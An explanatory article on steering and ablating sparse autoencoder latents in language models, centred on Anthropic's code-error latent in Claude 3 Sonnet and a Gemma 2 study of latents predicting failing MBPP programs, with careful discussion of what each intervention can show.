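# Steering code correctness with sparse autoencoder latents

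## Sparse autoencoder latents and the ways to change them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components from a very large dictionary. Each component is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. Researchers have found latents that correlate with famous bridges, sadness, names the model does not recognise, and faulty computer code. They can turn a latent up, down or off while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Changing a model's output by changing its internal activity is called steering.

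Suppose a language model reads a Python function with the parameters `price` and `quantity`, and the last line returns `price * quantitty`. One latent becomes active at the misspelt name, and the model then continues the text with a `NameError`. The same latent is active on division by zero and on calls with the wrong type of argument, and it stays at zero on working code. The latent may have produced the error message. Another part of the network may instead have registered the bug and produced the message, while the latent became active because both depend on something earlier in the network. The observation fits both explanations equally well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a latent of this sort in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and acknowledges that a latent could respond consistently to something and still have no function. Testing which explanation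 is right requires an intervention, and the available interventions change the model in quite different ways.

### The residual stream and the dictionary

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks read the stream and add their results to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update for position $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

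$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Each block adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there, so that output can reach any later block. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore likens the stream to a shared communication channel. The stream is also a convenient place to intervene, because a vector added at one layer reaches all later layers.

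An SAE works on the stream at one chosen layer. Call the stream vector at one position $x$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every latent $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU is the function that returns its input when the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the stream from those activations:

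$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent contributes when it is active. The simplest convention, which Templeton and colleagues use, is to give every $d_i$ a length of 1, so that the activation alone sets the size of the contribution.

The SAE's training loss has two competing terms. One penalizes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The other penalizes activation, which keeps most latents at zero most of the time. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, the largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions in that work explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the stream. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, can therefore contain up to 35 per cent of the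 variance, which no latent captures.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used ready-made SAEs for Google's Gemma 2. These SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which returns zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, so activations still cannot be negative.

Each latent thus has two vectors. The encoder vector $w_i$ determines when the latent is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it contributes. Training does not force the two to be the same. When an experimenter shifts the stream along $d_i$, the effect depends on how later layers use that direction, not on when the latent is active on its own.

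### Four interventions

To clamp a latent is to hold its activation at a chosen value $c$, whatever the input would have produced. Templeton and colleagues split the stream into the reconstruction and the error, replace $f_i(x)$ with $c$ inside the reconstruction, and put the untouched error back. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

If the experimenter passed on the altered reconstruction without the error, the model would also lose everything that the SAE failed to capture, and a change in the output might come from that loss. Templeton and colleagues clamp the latent at every token position and state $c$ in multiples of the highest activation they recorded for it.

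To ablate a latent is to clamp it to zero:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

This takes away exactly what the latent was contributing. Where it was contributing nothing, nothing changes.

To add a latent is to put a fixed multiple of its decoder direction into the stream, without regard to its current activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The decoder is a sum, so raising a latent's activation by $\alpha$ is equivalent to adding $\alpha d_i$, as Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Adding the vector has become the usual method, and it requires only a stored vector while the model runs, not the encoder. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for the Qwen models, gives the same formula. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) sets $\alpha$ to plus or minus twice the latent's peak activation.

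Weight orthogonalisation edits the model itself. Take any matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream, and treat $d$ as a row vector of length 1. The edit is

$$W_{\mathrm{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

The product $W d^{\top}$ gives the component of each row of $W$ along $d$, and the edit subtracts that component from the row. Every row is then perpendicular to $d$, so any combination of the rows is too. Ferrando and colleagues apply this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, in all layers. The change is permanent and applies to every prompt.

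The differences are easier to see with a made-up example, in which a latent has a unit decoder direction $d$ and a highest recorded activation of 10. Its activation is 4 on one token and 0 on another.

| Intervention | Change where activation is 4 | Change where activation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 3 times the maximum | $+26d$ | $+30d$ |
| Ablate | $-4d$ | none |
| Clamp to −5 times the maximum | $-54d$ | $-50d$ |
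| Add 29 | $+29d$ | $+29d$ |

If a latent's maximum activation is 10 and its current activation is 4, clamping it to 3 times the maximum sets it to 30, which adds 26. For positive steering, clamping and adding hardly differ. Clamping to 30 is nearly the same experiment as adding 29, the strength Tahimic and Cheng chose for one latent in Gemma 2.

Clamping a latent to a negative value does more than switch it off. A ReLU latent cannot become negative by itself, so a clamp to −5 times the maximum moves the stream to a point that no setting of the latent could have produced. Of the 54 units in the example, 4 remove the latent's contribution and the other 50 push in the opposite direction. The clamp also pushes on tokens where the latent was inactive and an ablation would have done nothing.

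The opposite of a latent's direction may also have its own meaning. When a network has more features to represent than dimensions, one stable arrangement puts two unrelated features at opposite ends of a single axis. Subtracting a large amount of one feature then adds the other. Danilov and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3, where adding some latents made the text more literary and subtracting the same latents brought out the model's assistant persona.

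Weight orthogonalisation has no row in the table because the size of the change it makes is not fixed. It removes the stream's whole component along $d$, which usually differs from the latent's own 4 units. A dictionary with far more latents than the stream has dimensions cannot have all its directions perpendicular, so other latents contribute a little along $d$, and the reconstruction error may too. If the total along $d$ were 7, ablating the latent would leave 3 and orthogonalising would leave none. Orthogonalisation also acts at every layer, whereas the SAE that supplied $d$ describes only one.

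The raw size of a push means little without the length of the stream vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the vector's average length at the layers they steered in three small models and found about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. An addition of 29 would be under 4 per cent of that length in the Gemma model and more than 80 per cent in the Llama model. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550, around twice the length of the stream vector at the relevant layers. At that strength, the added direction dominates everything else the model has computed at that position.

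### Sufficient, necessary, or only sensitive

A latent is sufficient for an effect if raising it causes the effect where it would otherwise be absent. For example, the model prints an error message for working code when the experimenter raises the latent. A latent is necessary if removing (ablating) it prevents an effect that would otherwise occur, such as an error message for buggy code. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither finding implies the other. They illustrate this with logic gates, and although they discuss a related technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another, the illustration also applies to latents.

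If a model prints an error message whenever latent A or latent B is active, raising either one produces the message. When both are active, ablating only one has no effect because the other still triggers the message, so an experimenter who only ablates single latents would miss both. If the message instead requires A and B together, ablating either one stops it, but raising only one on clean code does nothing. An experimenter who only raises single latents would miss this mechanism.

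Real models seem to contain the "or" arrangement often, which makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they already knew was tied to it. One reason they give is that SAEs often split one concept across several latents, so the others still work when one is ablated. The other is that the model attends to the same information at more than one token, so it can recover at one position what it lost at another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one. In one study they cite, the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

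Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, labelled as relating to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one latent was suppressed, but suppressing all three replaced their content with placeholder words, although the strict detector flagged only 7 of 72 completions. They call the three latents jointly necessary. This is a loose use of "necessary", because they suppressed each latent by adding −500 times its direction, which, like the negative clamp above, goes well beyond removing the latent.

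An ablation that does change the output is better evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda object to zeroing activations in general because zero has no special meaning for an ordinary activation. This objection is much weaker for SAE latents, which are zero on nearly all tokens. Ablating a code error latent on buggy code may produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but it departs far less from natural activations than clamping the latent to several times its maximum does.

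Success with a large positive push is easier to get and proves less. It shows only that later layers are sensitive to the direction $d$. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call this finding a control handle, meaning that the experimenter has found something that changes the output but has not shown that the model itself changes the output that way. They sort evidence into the three rungs of a ladder proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A latent that is active on buggy code is evidence of association, while a clamp that changes the average output over a set of prompts is evidence about an intervention. The third rung is for counterfactuals, such as the claim that this model would not have printed this message for this program if the latent had been at zero. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on this rung. Rerunning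 one prompt with the latent at zero is easy, but deciding what to hold fixed during the rerun, including backups, is hard. Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

A latent's decoder direction can steer a model even when the latent plays no part in the behaviour. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows this in a toy network small enough for the right answer to be known. The network compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions, keeping only the 22 most important. Bal trained SAEs on it and matched each surviving feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign. For some features, the matched latent was never active when the feature was present, and ablating it had exactly zero effect. Yet pushing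 along its decoder direction, with the correct sign, steered the feature precisely. This happens because the network represents two features as opposite directions on one axis. The encoder passes only positive values, so the latent is active for only one of the two features, but its decoder direction can be used to steer both. The toy network does not show how often this happens in a large language model, but it does show that steering and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same latent even when both experiments are sound.

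Experiments that replace the part of an activation lying along one direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a direction can combine two unrelated ones, one that varies between prompts but has no effect downstream and another that affects the output. Changing the activation along the combined direction alters the output, so the experiment appears to have found a mechanism even though the model was not using that direction to carry the information.

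Weight orthogonalisation comes closest to a test of necessity in which backups cannot compensate, at least when they write along the same direction. However, the method is broad, so if the model fails afterwards, this shows only that something needed the direction $d$. That may be another latent that overlaps with $d$, or a different layer's use of the same direction.

Evidence is most persuasive when interventions that fail in different ways agree, as they did in a study outside code by Ferrando and colleagues. They found a latent in Gemma 2 that is active on names unfamiliar to the model, such as that of an invented basketball player. When they asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown people, films, songs and cities, adding the latent raised the refusal rate to almost 100 per cent. Orthogonalising the weights against the same direction made refusals much rarer. The first result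 bears on whether the direction is sufficient for refusal, and the second on whether it is necessary. The first would be weak evidence alone, because the steering strengths were twice the length of the residual stream.

### Three meanings of "handling errors"

Sufficiency and necessity are always for some particular effect, and studies of code latents measure at least three effects under similar names.

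A model may predict an error message, continuing a buggy Python session with the traceback that an interpreter would print. Clamping the code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet tested this behavior. A model may also judge code to be wrong, either by saying so when asked or through an internal signal that separates faulty programs from sound ones. And a model may write code that works, which an experimenter checks by running the program against tests. Tahimic and Cheng use this last standard and count a program as correct only if it passes all three of its task's tests.

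A program can be incorrect without producing an error message. For example, a function that should return the larger of two numbers might return the smaller one. It runs normally, so there is no error message to predict, but it fails its tests. A correct program can also produce an error message, as when a function meant to reject negative inputs prints a traceback for −1. A model might recognise a mistake in finished code and still make the same mistake when writing its own, as people do.

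The timing of the measurement also differs. In the first two cases the faulty code already exists, so a latent can respond to the bug itself. Tahimic and Cheng record activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, so a latent they link to failure cannot be reacting to a bug in that answer. At most, it reflects something about the task, or about the model's state after reading it, that makes a failing program more likely.

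## Clamping a code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published its experiments on a code error latent in May 2024, about two months after it released Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so its date there can make the work look recent. Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it and have tried the method on open models instead.

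The latent, labeled 1M/1013764, comes from the smallest of three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The dictionaries have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

### When the latent is active

Templeton and colleagues started from a Python session with a misspelt variable:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
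...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The latent is active almost continuously over `rihgt`. It is also active on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, whose syntax looks nothing like Python's. It stays inactive when the same misspelling appears in an English request for simpler walking directions, so it is not a general detector of typos. It also responds to code with no misspelling, such as `1 / 0` and a function call to print "hello" −1 times. Templeton and colleagues then searched ordinary text for other places where the latent was active and found array overflows, strings passed where a function needs an integer, writes to a null pointer and programs that exit with an error code.

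"Scaling Monosemanticity" concludes that the latent represents a broad variety of code errors but does not claim that it covers every kind. It suspects that many other latents represent other kinds.

Some of the examples are errors only in a loose sense, because the code looks wrong to a reader but may run without raising an error. In one, a function that prints "hello" `n` times is called with `n` set to −1. The function loops over `range(n)`, which is empty when `n` is −1, so Python prints nothing and raises no error. One of the top examples from ordinary text contains `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1`, an infinite loop that the programmer may have intended.

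All the evidence so far concerns how the latent responds to the model's input. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that are more sensitive to the input from latents that have more effect on the output. Only the clamps provide evidence on whether 1M/1013764 is the second kind.

### Three clamps on a Python session

The clamp covers every token position, so it acts both while Claude processes the function and while it generates the continuation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) adopts this method from Templeton and colleagues for its experiments.

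Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a latent outside its observed range to get interesting results. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model tends to break down and may repeat one token indefinitely.

The prompt is the session above with `right` spelt correctly, so the correct output is 3. With the latent clamped to 3 times its maximum, Claude instead prints a traceback ending in a `TypeError`, which states that Python cannot add an `int` to an `int`. Python would not print this error, because it can add two integers. The traceback does quote the line `return left + right` accurately and give the correct types for the arguments. It also places the code in a file called `add.py` in somebody's Documents folder, and the path includes a real person's name, which Anthropic redacted. The code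 was typed into a session, not saved in a file, so Python would give its location as `<stdin>`. Claude also gives `<stdin>` when it predicts the traceback for the misspelt version without a clamp.

The prompt now contains a bug, the misspelt variable `rihgt`. Without the clamp, Claude correctly predicts a `NameError` for the undefined variable. With the latent clamped to −5 times its maximum, Claude outputs 3, the result the function would have returned if the variable had been spelt correctly. To get 3, Claude still has to treat `rihgt` as the second argument and add 2 to 1, so it still understands what the function is meant to do.

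Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum and added an extra `>>>` to the end of the buggy prompt. Python prints `>>>` when it is ready for the next line of code, so the extra one indicates that somebody is about to type. Claude then rewrote the whole function with `right` spelt correctly. They call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt, but they think the fact that it happens at all suggests a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

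This last result needs more caution than they give it. The unclamped output printed beside it is the same `NameError` traceback as before, which follows a prompt without the extra `>>>`. The paper doesn't show what Claude writes after the extra `>>>` without clamping. Claude might also retype the function correctly in that case, since people who have just made a typo often do. Each of the three clamps is also shown with only one prompt and one continuation, without the success rate over many programs that later studies of code latents report.

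Templeton and colleagues tested whether a simpler direction would have worked as well. They subtracted the model's activations on examples without a concept from its activations on one or a few examples with it, then added multiples of the difference to the residual stream. They tried this for seven concepts for which steering with a latent had succeeded. The difference vector worked about as well for two of them, but for the other five, including code errors, only the latent was useful. They tuned the strengths by hand, and they acknowledge that a vector built from so few examples is a weak baseline. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that just any direction loosely connected with errors would have produced the invented traceback.

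### A judgement about the code, or a push towards error messages

Elsewhere in the paper, Templeton and colleagues write that the latent can make Claude "believe that correct code will throw exceptions". On this reading, the latent represents the code as broken. Later layers use that representation, and the traceback is one of several results.

Alternatively, the latent may just make traceback text more likely. In training data, faulty code in a Python session usually comes just before a traceback, so a latent that helps predict tracebacks would also be active on faulty code. The clamp acts at every position, including where Claude generates the first word after `add(1, 2)`, so it could raise the probability of `Traceback` there without changing the model's representation of the function.

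The two explanations agree about most of what Anthropic tried and disagree about experiments that do not appear in the paper:

| Experiment | If the latent carries a judgement | If the clamp favours traceback text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× on correct code, in a session | Traceback | Traceback | Traceback |
| −5× on buggy code, in a session | 3 | 3, the next likeliest line | 3 |
| −5× on buggy code, extra `>>>` | New code, with no reason to retype the function | New code, typo as likely as before | Function retyped without the typo |
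| 3× on correct code, asked "Does this contain a bug?" | Yes | No | Not reported |
| 3× on correct code, asked "Is this free of bugs?" | No | Yes | Not reported |
| 3× on the function's own tokens only | Traceback | 3 | Not reported |

Neither explanation accounts well for the retyped function. Suppressing tracebacks alone should not correct a variable name. And if the clamp had made the model treat the function as correct, retyping it would be unlikely, since programmers seldom redefine a function that works. The retyping fits better with a broader version of the second explanation, in which the latent affects the probability of any faulty text, including tracebacks and typos. If that version is right, clamping the latent to a high value should make Claude write buggy code when asked for a function.

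Templeton and colleagues report a similar experiment on a different latent, 1M/570621, which is active on security vulnerabilities. When they clamp it to 5 times its maximum, Claude writes a C program that allocates one byte too few for a string and never frees the memory. Claude normally gets both right. They do not report how clamping 1M/1013764 affects code that Claude writes from scratch.

The call that prints "hello" −1 times gives the judgement reading some support, because the latent is active there although no traceback would follow. The support is limited, since Claude may wrongly expect a traceback, and the paper does not include its prediction for that session. The invented file path is weak evidence against the judgement reading, because it seems to be carried over from tracebacks in general and has little to do with this session. But correct code has no true error to report,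 so a model that had judged it broken would also have to invent the details.

None of the three clamping experiments includes a direct question to the model about the code. Such a question would be a better test than having the model continue a session, provided the experimenter asked it both ways round, as in the table. Otherwise, a clamp that only made the model more likely to answer "yes" would look like a change in its judgement.

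An experiment on a smaller model shows that interventions can change a model's verdict on code, though it does not show this for clamping an error latent. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, had Gemma 2 2B classify 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, then intervened on functions it had classified correctly. When they replaced the activations at layer 11 with their average over the dataset, the model still correctly classified only 6 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 65 per cent of the safe ones. When they switched off 20 neurons in layer 7, chosen because they were more active on vulnerable code, it correctly classified about 51 per cent of the vulnerable functions. Injecting the average activation of safe functions at layer 14 changed more than 45 per cent of the "vulnerable" verdicts to "safe".

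These interventions are blunt. A model that has lost most of a layer's information may default to one answer, which here seems to be "safe". The verdict also concerns a different kind of fault from an undefined variable, since a vulnerable function usually compiles and runs. SAE latents can be used to find bugs without asking the model for a verdict. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) trains a separate classifier, such as a logistic regression, on the latents to tell buggy Java functions from their patched versions. If the classifier succeeds, the latents contain the information, but the model may not use it when asked.

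### Clamp values the latent never reaches

Another difficulty is that the latent reaches neither clamp value on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show how much this can matter. They repeated the kind of steering that Ferrando and colleagues had used to produce refusals, on the same Gemma 2 latent for unfamiliar names, and raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent.

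They then changed the latent only at the last token of the name, and compared two values. A value near the 95th percentile of the latent's natural activations changed the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so it may have had no effect. The value that the original steering reaches, which is higher than any natural activation they recorded, raised the share by 12 points. They also fitted a separate direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to a natural value did change behaviour, so the method can detect an effect when there is one.

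Anthropic could easily run the same test on 1M/1013764 by recording the latent's activation on `rihgt` and copying that value into the correct function at `right`. Che and Li call this installation, and they call the reverse, copying the value from `right` into the buggy function, removal. If installation produced a traceback, it would show that the latent's ordinary activity is enough to cause one, without clamping the latent to a value that Claude never produces itself.

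A weak result would be harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they need extreme values because they change one latent at a time, whereas several related latents are active together on ordinary text. If so, a single latent at its natural value would have little effect even if the model relied on the whole group, and clamping it to 3 times its maximum would crudely compensate for the others. This is a reasonable defence of the large clamp, but it also weakens the claim that this particular latent controls how Claude handles errors.

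### The addition latent

The evidence is stronger for another latent in the same dictionary, 1M/697189, which is active on the names of functions that add. If a program defines `bar` as `x + y`, the latent is active when the program later calls `bar`, but it is inactive if `bar` multiplies. When `bar` contains no arithmetic and only calls another function, the latent is active on `bar` if that other function adds and inactive if it multiplies.

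To test the latent's effect, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a function `foo` that returns `x * y`, followed by a call to `foo(1, 2)`, and asked what the code would output. Claude normally explains that the function returns the product and answers 2. With the latent clamped to 5 times its maximum, Claude answers 3 and explains that `foo` returns the sum of its arguments.

This comes closer to showing that a latent carries information the model uses. Here Claude answers a question about the code, whereas in the code error experiments it continues a session. The most important evidence is the digit 3, which appears nowhere in the program, so the clamp seems to have made the model carry out a different calculation. A latent that only made words about addition more likely would not be expected to produce the correct sum. Claude's explanation is weaker evidence, because Claude writes it after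 the 3 and may be fitting it to the answer it has already given.

The errors also differ in kind. In the invented traceback, Claude quotes the function accurately but is wrong about what Python can do with it. Under the addition clamp, it misdescribes the function itself, even though the prompt still contains `x * y`.

The addition clamp is a single printed example at an unnatural value, but Templeton and colleagues also have evidence for the addition latent that does not depend on a clamp. When they asked Claude to execute code containing a real addition function, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated contribution to the answer, an estimate based on the model's unclamped activations. They give no such estimate for the code error latent.

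### An objection about the latent's name

The label "code error" comes from the examples on which the latent is strongly active. Robert Aizi, who had worked on sparse autoencoders, thought such names give a false sense of security. In his LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he imagines a safety system that shuts an AI down whenever the code error latent is too active. He expects constant false alarms, because the latent "fires on many things that aren't code error". Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss real errors.

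Aizi's evidence comes from another latent, which Anthropic named "Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic had an automatic scorer rate how well the name fitted texts at different levels of the latent's activation. The scorer found no connection with the bridge in the median text where the latent was active. Aizi estimated by eye, from the graph, that the name suited fewer than 10 per cent of the latent's activations. He is extrapolating, because Anthropic drew such graphs for four latents and the code error latent was not one of them. The extrapolation is fair, since Templeton and colleagues found that these latents become less specific as activation weakens, and the endless loop shows that even strong activation need not mean a mistake.

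The objection also limits what the clamps can show. They hold the latent at 3 times its maximum, far above the level at which its name fits best. Claude's invented traceback may therefore reflect the direction's effect at full strength fairly well but be a poor guide to what the latent contributes on an average token, where it is weakly active and perhaps doing something else.

In a reply in the same thread, a commenter argued from the code error example that if the latent's weak activations serve other computations, switching the latent off should damage those computations. The commenter also cited Anthropic's own result, described as "ablating the code-error feature" and getting a non-error output from buggy code, as evidence against the possibility that errors are also represented in the weak activations of latents with quite different names.

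But Anthropic clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum instead of ablating it. A push that strong in the opposite direction could suppress the error message no matter how many latents carried information about the bug, so the experiment can't settle the point the commenter cited it for. Setting the latent to zero could settle it, because if the `NameError` still appeared, something else in the model would have to be carrying information about the bug.

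### Activation strength and ablation effect

Templeton and colleagues did set latents to zero, but on prompts unrelated to code. One was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured the difference between Claude's logits for "Sacramento" and "Albany", which are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Then they set each active latent to zero at one token position at a time and recorded how much the difference changed.

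The five latents with the largest ablation effect represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which together form a sensible chain of reasoning. Ranking latents by activation would not have identified this set. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California latent the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effect.

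A better guide was attribution, the same kind of estimate that Templeton and colleagues used for the addition latent. For latent $i$ it is

$$A_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a word's logit. The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction in which a small change to the stream would most increase the preference for Sacramento. Attribution is large when the latent is active and its decoder direction $d_i$ also points that way, so it estimates the effect of an ablation without the need for a separate run per latent. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effect. Over this prompt and one about a man's mood, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect of ablation, and activation had a correlation of only 0.12. Templeton and colleagues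 call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked, and the results also depend on which wrong answer they compare with the right one.

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) found a similar mismatch in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. It ranked the heads of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in two ways. One ranking used probes, small classifiers that try to detect vulnerable code. The other used how far switching off a head shifts the model's preference between a safe and a vulnerable continuation. The top heads in the two rankings were largely different.

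A result from Al Atiiq and colleagues is further evidence for this. They describe several heads in Gemma 2 as safety detectors because they attend more sharply to safe code, and propose that the model calls code vulnerable when these detectors don't activate. Switching one off should then lead the model to call more code vulnerable. But when they switched off one of their five top-ranked heads, the model missed 38 per cent of the vulnerable functions it had previously caught, and still labelled 95 per cent of the safe ones correctly.

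1M/1013764 is active almost continuously on `rihgt`, but this is weak evidence that Claude's `NameError` depends on it. Templeton and colleagues report neither an ablation nor an attribution for this latent. The buggy session would have suited both methods because it has two clear continuations to compare, `Traceback` and `3`.

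## Finding Gemma 2 latents that go with failing programs

Templeton and colleagues began with a bug and looked for a latent that became active on it. In October 2025, Tahimic and Cheng instead had a model attempt a large set of programming tasks, tested its programs, and searched for latents whose activity differed between the tasks it passed and those it failed.

The model was the base version of Gemma-2-2b, which continues text but was not trained to follow instructions. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of about 1,000 short exercises. Each prompt contains a description of the task, three tests and the comment `# Solution:`, which makes the model more likely to write code. One task asks for a function that finds the path with the smallest sum across a grid of numbers, and its tests give three grids with the right answers. Gemma wrote one program per task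 at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, so a repeat run should give the same program. Its programs passed all three tests on 29.9 per cent of the tasks.

Half of the tasks were used to choose the latents, 10 per cent to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40 per cent to measure the results. This split, the two scores described below, and the choice to record activations at the last prompt token all come from Ferrando and colleagues.

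### Two scores for choosing latents

Tahimic and Cheng first dropped every latent that was active on more than 2 per cent of a sample of general text, because these probably track ordinary language. They ranked the rest in two ways, one to find latents that predict the outcome and the other to find candidates for steering.

For prediction they used a t-statistic, which compares two averages and allows for the spread around them. For latent $j$ it is

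$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{pass}} - \mu_j^{\text{fail}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{pass}})^2}{N^{\text{pass}}} + \dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{fail}})^2}{N^{\text{fail}}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's non-zero activations, and $N$ is the number of tasks in each group. The latent with the highest value became the predictor of success. Swapping "pass" and "fail" reverses the sign, and the latent with the highest value after the swap became the predictor of failure.

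Leaving out the zeros makes the t-statistic measure how strongly a latent is active when it is active at all, regardless of how often that happens. But Tahimic and Cheng define $N$ as the number of all tasks in a group, including those where the latent was at zero. A latent that was active on only a handful of tasks therefore gets a standard error as small as if it had been active on all of them, which inflates its score.

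For steering they used a separation score, which has the opposite blind spot:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{pass}} - f_j^{\text{fail}}$$

The term $f_j$ is the share of tasks in a group on which the latent is active, however weakly. Tahimic and Cheng reasoned that a good steering latent should work like a switch, on for one kind of task and off for the other. The highest scores over all 26 layers picked out four different latents:

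| Role | Layer | Latent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts success | 16 | 14439 | t = 5.086 |
| Predicts failure | 19 | 5441 | t = 5.680 |
| Steers towards success | 16 | 11225 | s = 0.221 |
| Steers towards failure | 25 | 2853 | s = 0.201 |

A separation score of 0.221 means that the latent only weakly distinguishes passing tasks from failing ones. It could be active on 60 per cent of the passing tasks and 38 per cent of the failing ones. Even if it were never active on a failing task, it would be inactive on 78 per cent of the passing ones. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, found latents that were active almost exclusively on either familiar or unfamiliar names. Unlike the MBPP search, theirs also required a latent to do well on players, films, songs and cities separately, which guards against choosing one that merely tracks a single topic.

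The search was also very wide. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a catalogue page for the layer 12 dictionary, lists 16,384 latents, and 26 layers of that size have about 426,000 in total. If none of these had anything to do with passing or failing, and each t-statistic were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the largest would still typically be about 4.7. This estimate is rough, since the filter shortens the list and real latents overlap, but it makes the winning scores of 5.086 and 5.680 look less impressive. Shuffling the pass and fail labels and repeating the search would have shown how high a score chance alone could produce. Tahimic and Cheng report no such test, so the results on held-out tasks matter more than the scores in the table.

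Both scores depend only on when a latent is active, not on its decoder direction, so they are not evidence that adding the latent would change the program Gemma writes.

### A signal from before the code exists

Gemma has not started writing its program at the last prompt token, so the four latents cannot be responding to a bug in it. They may respond to a hard task, an unfamiliar kind of task, or an internal sign that Gemma has no good plan for the task.

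Tahimic and Cheng describe the failure predictor as an anomaly detector that picks up irregularities typical of errors. Their evidence is a list of the tokens that the latent makes more likely, headed by variants of `None` and including the Japanese word for "none". But that list comes from the decoder direction, so it shows how the latent would affect Gemma's output, not what activates the latent. Gemma may tend to write `None` when it has no solution, which would fit the list but have nothing to do with detecting errors in code.

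Other researchers have studied how models represent the correctness of code they have read. *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (Ribeiro, Spiess et al., 2025) put a finished program into the prompt, once correct and once incorrect, and took the main direction along which the model's activations differed. This direction can respond to the bug itself, but it seems to be fragile. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) varied the prompt, the token position and how the direction was computed, and found that no single configuration was best across models and benchmarks. It also tried pairs of programs that differed only in the fault, which should have given a cleaner direction but did not help.

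### Prediction scores against the base rate

Each predictor flags a task when its activation exceeds a threshold. Tahimic and Cheng measure how well this works in two ways. The first, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. For the failure predictor, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failing task has a higher activation than a randomly chosen passing one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both predictors reach about 0.6. On a test set of this size, guessing would seldom give a figure more than 0.06 from 0.5, so the connection between activation and correctness is probably real but weak.

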